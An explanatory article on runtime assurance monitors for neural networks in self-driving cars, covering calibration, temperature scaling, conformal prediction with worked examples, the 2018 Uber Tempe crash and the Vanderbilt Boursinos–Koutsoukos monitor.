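# Runtime confidence monitors for learned perception and control in self-driving vehicles and other cyber-physical systems

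## Why learned perception and control need a monitor while they run

A runtime confidence monitor is a program that runs beside a neural network inside a machine and estimates, for each new input, whether the machine can rely on the network's output. Researchers who work on cars and robots usually call it an assurance monitor. These machines are cyber-physical systems, which means their software senses the physical world through instruments and acts on it through brakes, motors and steering. Self-driving cars are the best-known example, and others include aircraft autopilots, delivery robots and medical robots. A software error in one of these systems can cause a collision.

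Self-driving vehicles and other cyber-physical systems increasingly use learned components, which engineers train on data instead of writing out as rules. Research papers call them "learning-enabled components." They are usually deep networks, which are long chains of numerical operations with weights learned from the training data. Deep networks do well at tasks for which nobody has managed to write good rules, such as telling a cyclist from a mailbox. They also make errors, often with high confidence scores.

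### From the sensor to the steering wheel

The University of York review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the work of an autonomous system into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. In a car, the sensors are cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser light. Perception software turns the sensor data into information a planner can use, such as the location of a pedestrian or the speed limit. The planner predicts how the objects around the car will move and picks a course. Low-level controllers then turn that course into commands to the actuators, the devices that move the brakes and wheels.

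Engineers can put learned components at several points along this path. In a car with separate components, one network may read traffic signs and another may find pedestrians, while conventional code does the planning. An engineer can inspect what passes between the parts and attach a monitor to each network. A single network can instead turn the camera image directly into a steering angle. This design produces no intermediate list of objects to check. Because the angle is a continuous value, a useful warning has to indicate how far off it might be, whereas a warning about a sign reader concerns which label is right.

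Many systems fall in between. Researchers at Vanderbilt University have worked with a simulated emergency brake in which a network estimates the distance to an obstacle. They have also used data from a small robot with 24 ultrasound sensors, where the network picks one of four moves to keep the robot close to a wall. In all of these designs, a wrong output passes to components that have no independent way to detect the error.

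### What testing beforehand leaves open

Engineers traditionally show that a machine is safe by writing down what each part must do, testing whether it does so, and collecting the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that somebody must approve before deployment. *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2020) explains why this approach works poorly for deep networks.

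An engineer can specify how many milliseconds a brake may take to reach full pressure and then measure it, but nobody can specify what a pedestrian looks like in the same way. The specification of a perception network is instead a set of thousands of labeled images, so there is in effect no specification for situations missing from those images.

Every real network has an error rate above zero, and testing can only estimate it. Suppose a sign reader gets 35 of 1,000 test images wrong. The estimated error rate is 3.5%, but because of chance, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.4% to 4.6%. More test images would narrow that range, but even a precise error rate wouldn't show whether the network is misreading the sign now in front of the car.

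What a neural network has learned is spread over its weights in a form that people cannot easily follow. If the network labels a stop sign as a speed limit, an engineer has no rule to look up that would explain the error or show whether it will happen again.

The road does not always resemble the test set, though developers often assume that training data, test data and data from daily use all come from one distribution. Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to show how this assumption fails. A sign reader built for Europe may fail on a Chinese sign, which lies outside the conditions the car was designed for (its "operational design domain"). A rare European sign lies inside them, but may occur in too few training images for the network to learn it. The training settings with the best overall score may also leave the network unable to recognize some other sign.

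An out-of-distribution input comes from conditions other than those that produced the training data. The Chinese sign is one example, and a familiar sign at night is another if all the training images were taken in the daytime. At night, the distribution of inputs p(x) has changed, but p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, has not, and the right label is still on the network's list. No label on the list is right for the Chinese sign, so every answer the network can give is an error. Denser fog than the designers allowed for, a camera that delivers blurred images or a mounting that has begun to vibrate can change p(x) in the same way as nightfall. Some conditions are also rare in the training data from the start because collecting examples of them is expensive or dangerous.

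### Why the network's own score is a poor warning

A classifier already supplies a number that looks like a warning signal. Its last layer computes a raw score, or logit, for each label on its list, and a function called softmax turns the logits z₁ to z_K into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

With three labels and logits of 4, 2 and 1, softmax gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 after rounding. The largest of these, 0.84, serves as the network's confidence. The obvious monitor would raise an alarm whenever the confidence fell below a threshold such as 0.8.

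The softmax formula itself is a reason to doubt the confidence score. It depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of −4, −6 and −7 also give 0.84, even though they are all much lower. The probabilities must also add up to one, so a classifier that knows only European signs still divides all the probability among European labels when it sees a Chinese sign. If one of those labels fits a little less badly than the rest, the confidence comes out high.

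Even on familiar images, a network's confidence may not match its accuracy. A network is calibrated if the two match at every confidence level, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 are right. The common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of predictions in its bin. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.95, of which 85 are right, and another 100 at 0.60, of which 60 are right. The gaps are ten points and zero, so the expected calibration error is 5%. Because this figure is an average, it doesn't show that all of the error comes from the high-confidence predictions, which a driver would be most inclined to believe.

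Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found this kind of overconfidence in most of the networks they examined. They compared a five-layer network of an older design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. They offered a plausible mechanism but did not claim causality. Training minimises a loss that falls as the network assigns more probability to the correct label. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can continue to lower the loss by raising the network's confidence, and so the confidence rises. In one of their training runs, the test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%, while the quality of the probabilities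 got worse.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a single number T, the temperature, after training. T is chosen so that the probabilities fit a set of held-back labelled examples. With T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 1 from above become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence falls from 0.84 to 0.63. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does not change. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, the expected calibration error fell from 16.53% to 1.26%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes temperature scaling as the simplest and most effective correction after training.

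Guo and colleagues stated their assumption that the held-back examples and the test data come from the same distribution, which is doubtful on a road. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. They trained networks on ordinary photographs, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, including Gaussian blur, at five strengths. On undistorted images from CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection related to CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues had used temperature scaling to bring the calibration error of all five of their networks below 1%. On the distorted images, the median error after scaling was 4.9%, and for a quarter of the distortions it was 18% or more. Without scaling, those figures were 12.7% and 28.8%, so scaling still helped, but much less than its results on clean images would suggest. It helped even less on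 ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, where it reduced the upper-quartile error from 16.4% to 12.9%. On data about clicks on advertisements, scaling made the probabilities slightly worse.

T is a single number fixed on the old data, so the method lowers confidence by the same rule for familiar and unfamiliar images. If blur makes the network less accurate but leaves the gaps between its logits wide, the method can't lower the confidence to match. In the simplest of these experiments, networks trained on handwritten digits received images from an entirely different collection, and most of the methods tested still gave high confidence.

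Ovadia and colleagues got the best overall results from an ensemble, which averages the outputs of ten copies of a network trained from different random starting points. On the distorted ImageNet images, it kept the upper-quartile error to 5.3%. Ten networks need ten times the computation of one. About five gave most of the benefit, but even five are a heavy load for a car's computer.

These experiments tested networks from 2019 on small photographs, web images and artificial distortions, so the percentages are not estimates for a present-day car. The direction of the result is more likely to carry over, because it comes from fitting a correction under one set of conditions and applying it under another. Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021) cite the same work in *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction* when they note that temperature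 scaling does not guarantee calibration once the distribution shifts.

The year before, they had raised the more practical objection that temperature scaling does not show which confidence threshold would achieve a given error rate, or how many inputs would fall below that threshold. With perfect calibration, a manufacturer that tolerates one error in a hundred could meet that limit by accepting only outputs with a confidence of 0.99 or more, but perfect calibration is not achievable in practice. The number of rejected inputs matters because a threshold that rejected half of all traffic signs would make the car useless, even though it kept the error rate low.

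### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018 a test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place without a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. It was driving itself at about 45 mph, with one human operator on board to supervise. Investigators of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that looks into transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives this sequence:

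| Seconds before impact | Label for the pedestrian | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other, meaning unknown (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane |
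| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around is no longer possible; the system holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the system plans a gentle slowdown and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

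The sensors detected the woman almost six seconds before the crash, but the system never labelled her a pedestrian. The changing labels were so harmful because the software was designed to stop using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever its label changed. After each change, the software usually assumed the object was standing still, even though the woman was walking steadily across the road. It assumed no goal for an object labelled "other" and treated it as an obstacle only if it was already directly in the car's way. The designers had also made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

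The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, meaning that the situation called for harder braking than its limits allowed. By design, it then held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told the investigators that it had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. She was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, from about six seconds to about one second before the crash.

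The timing suggests that an assurance monitor could have helped. The system limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which deceleration could build up to 5 metres per second cubed. Under those limits, a car doing 45 mph needs roughly 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in a little over two seconds at constant speed. An alarm while the label kept switching, from 3.8 to 2.7 seconds before impact, would have left time for a full stop without an emergency manoeuvre. The system's diagnostics raised no such alarm and reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

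The *Vehicle Automation Report* does not show whether a confidence monitor would have fired in that window, because it lists labels and predicted paths but no confidence scores. A monitor that checks one input at a time might have found each lidar reading ambiguous, or it might have accepted "bicycle" because a bicycle was present. A simple rule that counted label changes would have detected the problem without statistics.

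An alarm would also have needed something to act on it. A monitor on the classifier could not have restored the discarded positions, removed the one-second delay or made the operator look up. The NTSB focused on these problems in its final report. It faulted Uber for managing its system's known limitations poorly, for an inadequate safety culture, and for switching off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or soften the impact.

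After the crash, Uber changed the software so that an object kept its history when its label changed, and it removed the braking delay. Uber reported that when it replayed the sensor data through the new version, the system classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. This was Uber's own simulation, it included other software changes, and the engineers already knew the details of the crash. The crash is a good argument for catching unreliable perception early, but it is much weaker evidence that a confidence monitor alone would have saved the woman's life, because the repairs that the investigators describe were to prediction, braking and supervision.

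### What a monitor has to deliver

The braking delay shows how much harm even the fear of false alarms can do, because engineers who do not trust a warning will build something to hold it back. Boursinos and Koutsoukos therefore ask for more than a low error rate. For each input, as it arrives, the monitor must either accept the network's output or raise an alarm. Errors among the accepted outputs must stay below a small bound that the user can set, and alarms must be few. The monitor must also finish in time for the car to use the result, with time and memory needs similar to those of the networks already on board.

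These requirements are hard to meet together at the pace of a moving car, though each is easy to meet alone. A monitor can catch every error by rejecting everything, or avoid all false alarms by accepting everything. Suppose a camera delivers ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. If the monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary images, that comes to 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds on average. No driver would put up with that, and a planner that braked each time would endanger the traffic behind. A false alarm rate that looks excellent in test results may therefore be unusable on a motorway, unless a further step combines the alarms from many images into one decision.

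There is less agreement on what should happen after an alarm. Boursinos and Koutsoukos assume that a human will handle any input with several plausible labels, so they want such inputs to be rare. The Tempe crash shows the risk of relying on a human. Uber's design also relied on a person to step in when the software ran out of options, and the NTSB described that person's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people pay less attention when they supervise a machine that mostly works.

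Boursinos and Koutsoukos did this work at Vanderbilt University. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, funded it through its Assured Autonomy programme, with further grants from the National Science Foundation and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. The project produced several monitors for different kinds of learned component, including detectors of unfamiliar camera images and checks on networks that estimate distance. According to Vanderbilt's project page, all these monitors are needed because conditions on the road may differ from those in training, and a low average error in training is not necessarily a good measure of whether a component is correct in use.

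For classifiers, Boursinos and Koutsoukos used conformal prediction, a statistical method that lets the user choose the error rate in advance. It suited the demand for bounded error well, but the existing versions compared each new input with stored examples. This takes little memory or time when the input is 24 ultrasound readings. With images, they wrote in 2021, the memory and time required can make the method impractical.

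## How conformal prediction bounds an error rate (2002 to 2018)

Conformal prediction turns any measure of how unusual an example is into a set of plausible labels with a known error rate. The user picks an error rate, such as 5%, and the method returns every label it cannot rule out at that rate. Alex Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and others at Royal Holloway, University of London, developed it from the late 1990s, and Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in the textbook *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005). *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) explains why the bound on the error rate holds for any underlying algorithm and any distribution of the data, as long as the order of the examples carries no information.

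Early versions of conformal prediction were too slow for deep networks. To decide whether a label was plausible for a new input, they added the input, with that label, to the old examples and repeated the computation. *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks* (2021) notes that this can require running the learning algorithm once per candidate label for every new input. In that case, a traffic-sign classifier with 43 labels would need 43 training runs for each image.

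In 2002 Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues cut this to a single round of training in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression*. They divided the labelled examples into a "proper training set" for training the model and a calibration set kept out of training. The method ranks every new input against the scores of the calibration examples. Later papers call this inductive or split conformal prediction.

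One test of the method used Boston house prices, with 382 examples for training and 99 for calibration. Over 100 random splits, intervals meant to contain the true price at least 95% of the time did so 97.2% to 98.8% of the time, depending on the settings. Holding examples back from training made the 95% intervals somewhat wider, with a median width of $11,800 against $9,300 for one of the older methods. At the 99% level, the new intervals were narrower.

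### Score, p-value and prediction set

The method starts from a nonconformity score, which measures how much an input paired with a candidate label differs from the known examples. For a classifier, one simple choice is one minus the softmax probability of the candidate label. Before the system is deployed, the method computes this score for each of the n calibration examples, paired with its true label.

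When a new input x arrives, the method pairs it with each candidate label y in turn, computes the score α(x, y), and ranks it against the calibration scores:

p(y) = (number of calibration scores ≥ α(x, y), plus 1) / (n + 1)

This is the p-value of the label y. The added 1 counts the new input itself, so p(y) is the share of all n + 1 scores that are at least as large as the new input's score. A small p-value means that few known examples looked as strange under their true labels as the new input does under y.

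The prediction set contains every label whose p-value exceeds the significance level ε, the error rate the user accepts. It may contain one label, several or none.

Suppose a sign reader knows three signs and has 19 calibration examples, with these scores in ascending order:

0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.13, 0.16, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31, 0.38, 0.47, 0.58, 0.71, 0.88

For a new image the network gives "stop" a probability of 0.55, "yield" 0.40 and "no entry" 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the calculation runs as follows:

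| Candidate label | Score | Calibration scores at least as large | p-value | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.45 | 4 | 5/20 = 0.25 | Yes |
| Yield | 0.60 | 2 | 3/20 = 0.15 | Yes |
| No entry | 0.95 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | No |

The prediction set is {stop, yield}, and a monitor that accepts only single labels would raise an alarm. If the user accepted an error rate of 0.2, only "stop" would remain. At 0.3 the set would be empty, because the image is somewhat strange under every label. At 0.04 the set would contain all three labels. Lowering ε can add labels to the set but never remove them, so a stricter error rate means more ambiguous answers.

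At ε = 0.1, a label is excluded from the prediction set exactly when its score is above 0.71, the second-largest calibration score. The car's computer therefore needs to store only that threshold, and the comparison takes almost no time. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023), in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, give this low overhead as a reason to use the method at run time in cyber-physical systems. Computing the score itself may take much more work.

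### Why the bound holds

The proof assumes only that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them has the same joint probability. Shafer and Vovk compare this to writing each example on a tile, shaking the tiles in a bag and drawing them out one by one. Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable. Consecutive video frames generally violate the assumption because each frame resembles the one before it.

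Each of the n + 1 examples gets a score, computed using its true label. The same rule must compute every score, and it must have been fixed in training without using any of these examples. The n + 1 scores are then exchangeable too, so the new example's score has probability 1/(n + 1) of taking each rank from largest to smallest.

Assume for the moment that no two scores are equal. If the new score has rank r, counting from the largest, then r − 1 calibration scores are above it and the true label's p-value is r/(n + 1). The method excludes the true label when r/(n + 1) ≤ ε, which is the same as r ≤ ε(n + 1). At most ε(n + 1) ranks satisfy this condition, so

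P(true label excluded) ≤ ε(n + 1) × 1/(n + 1) = ε

With 19 calibration scores and ε = 0.1, the prediction set excludes the true label only if the label's score is the largest or second largest of the 20, which happens with probability 2/20. Ties can only raise a p-value, so they make exclusion less likely. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) derives most of conformal prediction and a family of classical statistical tests from such elementary facts, none of which it presents as new or difficult.

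The proof does not depend on the quality of the network, so the bound is the same for a poor or overconfident network as for a good one. The poor network's prediction sets are larger, however, because it often gives true labels high scores, which raise the threshold. Only the order of the scores matters, so squaring them all would leave every set unchanged. The calibration examples have to stay out of training, because a network that has partly memorised them would give them unusually low scores. The threshold would then be too low for new inputs, and the method would exclude true labels too often.

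Conformal prediction can give intervals as narrow as those from methods that assume more about the data. Shafer and Vovk used 19 whole numbers from an urn experiment of 1900 to predict the twentieth. A standard formula that assumes a normal distribution gave a 95% interval from 10 to 23. Conformal prediction, assuming only exchangeability, gave the same interval, which contained the actual number, 16.

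### What happens without the added one

In their first paper on the Vanderbilt monitor, Boursinos and Koutsoukos leave out the added one and divide the count by n. In the example with three signs, the p-values become 4/19 (about 0.21), 2/19 (about 0.11) and 0. At ε = 0.1 the set is still {stop, yield}.

The difference appears when ε is small compared with 1/n. Suppose the user sets ε = 0.01 with the same 19 calibration scores. With the added 1, no p-value can fall below 1/20, so every label stays in the set. That set is correct but useless, because 19 examples are too few to support a claim about one error in a hundred. Without the added 1, any label with a score above 0.88 gets a p-value of zero and is removed from the set. The true label has the largest of the 20 scores with probability 1/20, so the real error rate is 5%, five times what the user asked for.

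In general, the omission can raise the bound from ε to at most ε + (1 − ε)/(n + 1). With 1,000 calibration examples and ε = 0.01, the bound rises from 1% to 1.1%, which would hardly matter in practice. Boursinos and Koutsoukos also describe the last step inconsistently. In their text, it keeps only labels with a p-value above ε, but in their pseudocode it also keeps labels with a p-value equal to ε. With the pseudocode's rule, the error rate in this example stays just below 1%.

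### An average over inputs and calibration sets

The bound of ε applies to the error rate averaged over all the inputs the system might receive and all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected.

A manufacturer collects only one calibration set, and an unlucky one can leave the threshold too low for as long as the car uses it. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows how likely this is. If the scores have a continuous distribution, the chance that the long-run error rate exceeds some value E equals the chance of getting at most ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋ − 1 successes in n independent trials, each with success probability E, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 19 calibration examples and ε = 0.1, the chance that the long-run error rate is above 20% is about 8%. With 999 examples and ε = 0.05, the chance that it is above 6.2% is about one in twenty. The average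 bound holds for a calibration set of any size, but a larger set makes it less likely that the long-run error rate is far above ε.

Averaging over inputs is the more serious limitation for a car. Suppose one image in ten comes from night driving, both in the calibration set and on the road. A monitor with ε = 0.05 could then exclude the true label on 1% of daytime images and 41% of night images, and its overall error rate would still be 5%.

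Vovk found a milder version of this in real data. He trained a spam filter on 2,602 messages, calibrated it on 999 and tested it on 1,000, with a target error rate of ε = 0.05. He repeated this with eight random splits. The average error rate was 5.75%, close to the target given chance variation in such small tests, but it was 3.64% for ordinary email and 9.06% for spam.

To correct this kind of imbalance, the method can rank a candidate label's score only against calibration examples that carry that label, instead of against the whole calibration set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this as splitting the data into classes and running conformal prediction within each one. The rank argument then applies to each class separately. In Vovk's experiment, this brought the error rates to 5.10% for email and 5.15% for spam.

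Calibrating each label separately requires a larger calibration set. To exclude a label at ε = 0.01, the method needs at least 99 calibration examples of that label, because the smallest possible p-value is one divided by the number of examples plus one. A classifier for 43 types of traffic sign would therefore need at least 4,257 examples, and some of those signs are rare. The same approach works for any other category with enough examples, such as night images, but engineers must define the category in advance and the car must be able to recognise it.

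### Errors among the accepted outputs

A monitor's users care most about the outputs it accepts. Boursinos and Koutsoukos treat a prediction set with a single label as a confident prediction with an error rate of ε. The proof doesn't establish that rate for single-label sets, because it bounds the error rate over all inputs together. Empty sets always count as errors, but sets that contain every label are always correct, so if there are many of these, the errors can concentrate in the remaining sets.

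Shafer and Vovk's experiments with iris flowers show how large the effect can be. They predicted which of two species a flower belonged to from its sepal length, using 24 other flowers as examples, and repeated this for 1,000 random samples with ε = 0.08. They used the older version of the method, which has the same bound. One of their scores compared the distance to the nearest flower of the same species with the distance to the nearest flower of the other. The sets built with this score missed the true species only 4.1% of the time, well within the 8% bound. But 795 of the 1,000 sets contained both species, and only 196 contained a single one. A monitor would have accepted those 196 predictions, and 32 of them were wrong, an error rate of 16%.

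A second score used the distance from the average of each species. It gave 474 single-label sets, of which 7% were wrong, although its overall error rate was higher, at 8.2%. The bound is the same whichever score is used, but the choice of score greatly affected how useful the output was.

If a share s of all inputs receives a single label, the error rate among those inputs can be as high as ε/s. This limit is close to ε when nearly every input gets a single label, and it rises as more inputs raise alarms instead. An engineer therefore has to measure the error rate among single-label inputs separately.

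### Why no method can guarantee each image

Ideally, the guarantee would hold for every individual input, such as the image in front of the car. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, call this conditional coverage and distinguish it from marginal coverage, the average guarantee described above. They credit Vovk, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, with proving that no useful method can provide exact conditional coverage without assumptions about the distribution of the data.

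The reason is that a camera almost never delivers exactly the same image twice. Suppose a method usually leaves "no entry" out of the set for images in some very small region of all possible images. There could be another world in which every image in that region shows a no-entry sign and everything else is the same. If the region is small enough, the training and calibration data will almost certainly contain no image from it in either world, so the method will behave the same way in both and will be wrong on most of those images in the second. A method whose guarantee has to hold in every possible world can avoid this only by keeping "no entry" in the set, and the same goes for every other label.

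For classification, Vovk showed that such a method must include each label with probability at least 1 − ε for practically every input that has no chance of occurring twice. With 43 signs and ε = 0.05, the sets would have to contain at least 40.85 labels on average. When the prediction is a number, such as a distance, the intervals would have to be infinitely long on average.

Barber and colleagues then examined a weaker requirement, that the error rate be at most 5% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all inputs. A crude way to meet it is to lower the overall error rate to 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%. Even if all the errors fell in one such group, they would make up at most 5% of it. For predictions of numbers, Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better, so the intervals have to be about as wide as 99.5% intervals. Engineers can get more useful guarantees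 if they limit the groups in advance, for example to sets of inputs that are close together.

These theorems apply to guarantees that assume nothing about the distribution. If label probabilities change smoothly between similar images, a method can approach conditional coverage as the amount of data grows. However, a car's finite calibration set cannot fully confirm this smoothness assumption.

### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

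The bound holds for any score, but a useful score for camera images was hard to find. Many conformal classifiers scored how unusual an input was by comparing it with the nearest stored examples. An early one, in *Transductive Confidence Machines for Pattern Recognition*, used the whole training set again for every new input. A colour image with one million pixels has three million values, so comparing it with 10,000 stored images takes about 30 billion subtractions.

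Distance between raw images is also an unreliable measure of how similar their meanings are. A stop sign at night may be closer, pixel by pixel, to a yield sign at night than to a stop sign at noon. If wrong labels score about as well as the right one, conformal prediction still keeps the error rate within the bound, but by returning large sets of labels.

The hidden layers of a deep network offer a way around this problem. Each layer turns its input into a new list of numbers, and in the later layers, images of the same class tend to have similar lists. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) compares these lists instead of the raw pixels. At every layer of a trained network, the method finds the 75 training images whose lists are most similar to the new image's. The nonconformity score of a candidate label is the number of these neighbours, across all layers, that have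 a different label.

If a network has four layers and 70 of the 75 neighbours at each layer are stop signs, "stop" gets a score of 20, while every other label scores at least 280. The method checks every layer because a misclassified image must at some point move from the neighbourhood of its true class to that of a wrong one, so its neighbours in the early layers may still have the right label and disagree with the network's final answer.

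The method compares these scores with those of a calibration set and predicts the label with the largest p-value. Papernot and McDaniel call this p-value the prediction's credibility, a term from the earlier conformal literature. Low credibility means that the image is unusual even for the label that fits it best. On a set of traffic sign images with 43 classes, using 850 images for calibration, the method was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 93.4% for the network alone, so the extra check did not reduce accuracy.

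They also tested two digit-recognition networks on unfamiliar inputs. On images of letters, the network for handwritten digits had an average softmax confidence of 33% and an average credibility of 6%. On photographs of animals and objects, the network for house numbers had averages of 52% and 15%.

This is encouraging, but the two scales are not directly comparable. On ordinary inputs, the p-value of the true label is spread roughly evenly between zero and one, so many correct predictions also have low credibility. A threshold of 0.15 could trigger an alarm on up to about 15% of ordinary images, far too many for a car. The averages also do not show what share of the unfamiliar images would fall below a stricter threshold. The low credibility of letters is an experimental finding that the conformal proof does not cover, because letters are not exchangeable with digits.

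Papernot and McDaniel were mainly interested in security, particularly adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly to make a network fail. On altered traffic signs, the benefit of their method depended strongly on the attack. Accuracy rose from 3.0% for the network alone to 74.5% against one attack, but only from 6.5% to 13.6% against another. They also designed an attack on the neighbour search itself, which succeeded on 70% of the house-number images they tried, though many of the altered images had also become ambiguous to people.

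The method also needs a lot of memory because it stores the values that every training image produces at every layer. The first layers of these fairly small networks produced tens of thousands of values per image. With 20,000 values per image and four bytes per value, a single layer would take about 4 gigabytes for 50,000 training images. Papernot and McDaniel sped up the search with hashing, which groups similar items so that the search can skip most of the others, but the method must still store the data.

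## The first monitor, built on a classifier's own features (January 2020)

The monitor that Boursinos and Koutsoukos published in January 2020 uses only a network's penultimate layer, the one just before the layer that computes the logits, whereas Deep k-Nearest Neighbors stores values from every layer. In their traffic-sign network, this layer turns an image of 32 × 32 pixels (3,072 colour values) into a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding. The network already computes this embedding to classify the image, so the monitor can get it without extra computation. The monitor can then measure how unusual an image is by the straight-line distance between its embedding and those of known images.

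### From an image to one of three outputs

The monitor uses inductive conformal prediction. For each new input, the network computes the embedding and the softmax probabilities, and the monitor scores every candidate label using one or the other. It then forms the prediction set for the chosen ε and counts the labels in it.

If the set contains one label, the monitor outputs 1 and the system can use the prediction. If it contains several, the monitor outputs "reject" and raises an alarm, which Boursinos and Koutsoukos expect a human to handle. If the set is empty, the monitor outputs 0, meaning no label is plausible.

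They distinguish an empty set from a set of several labels because the system may need to respond differently to each. An empty set may come from an out-of-distribution input. Boursinos and Koutsoukos added in 2021 that several labels may mean the user has asked for a smaller error rate than the network's accuracy can support. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) call these cases novelty rejection and ambiguity rejection, respectively, in *Classification with Reject Option*. Taking a second picture from closer up might settle an ambiguous sign, but it won't help if the network never learned the sign.

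In one worked example, the monitor uses nearest neighbours to score an image of a left-turn sign, then produces a set of possible labels that depends on the allowed error rate, ε. With ε from 0.001 to just under 0.003, the set holds four labels: turn left, slippery road, straight ahead or right, and an arrow pointing down to the right. From 0.003 to just under 0.018, only "turn left" and the downward arrow remain. From 0.018 to 0.1, the set holds only "turn left", which is correct. If a manufacturer allowed a 1% error rate, the monitor would raise an alarm for this image because two labels remain, but at 2% it would answer "turn left".

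When the score is based on neighbours, the single label in the set can differ from the network's own answer, and the algorithm doesn't check for this. The error bound applies to the label in the set, so a planner should use that label or treat a disagreement as another reason for an alarm.

### The scores and what they store

In the table, P(y) is the softmax probability of label y, K is the number of labels, and a centroid is the average embedding of all training examples that share a label.

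| Score | Formula for input x and candidate label y | Data to store besides the network and calibration scores |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | Number of the 15 nearest training embeddings whose label is not y | All training embeddings |
| One nearest neighbour | Distance to the nearest training embedding with label y ÷ distance to the nearest with any other label | All training embeddings |
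| Nearest centroid | Distance to the centroid of y ÷ distance to the nearest other centroid | One centroid per label |
| Margin | Largest P(j) among the other labels j, minus P(y) | Nothing |
| Brier | [(1 − P(y))² + sum of P(j)² over the other labels j] ÷ K | Nothing |

If 12 of the 15 nearest embeddings belong to left-turn signs and 3 to right-turn signs, the k-nearest-neighbour score is 3 for "left", 12 for "right" and 15 for every other label. If the closest left-turn embedding is at distance 2, and the closest embedding with any other label is a right-turn embedding at distance 5, the one-nearest-neighbour score is 2/5 = 0.4 for "left" and 5/2 = 2.5 for "right". The centroid score is calculated the same way, using class averages instead of individual embeddings.

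For the earlier image, with probabilities of 0.55 for "stop", 0.40 for "yield" and 0.05 for "no entry", the margin scores are −0.15, 0.15 and 0.50, and the Brier scores are 0.122, 0.222 and 0.455. Boursinos and Koutsoukos also tried one minus the softmax probability, which they call the hinge score, but it performed poorly and they left out the results. Applying temperature scaling first made little difference to the margin and Brier scores.

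With the margin score, the monitor accepts the top label when the gap between the two highest softmax probabilities reaches a threshold. The runner-up's score equals this gap, and the monitor drops the runner-up when the network misclassified at most a share ε of the calibration images by a gap at least as wide. This gives users a rule for deriving the threshold from the error rate they want, which Boursinos and Koutsoukos found missing in temperature scaling.

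### Two ways to choose ε

Boursinos and Koutsoukos suggest choosing a small ε based on the application's safety requirements and accepting the resulting number of alarms. Alternatively, engineers can use a validation set (labelled examples set aside for such decisions) to find the smallest ε that leaves no prediction set with more than one label. This removes the alarms but does not fix the error rate in advance.

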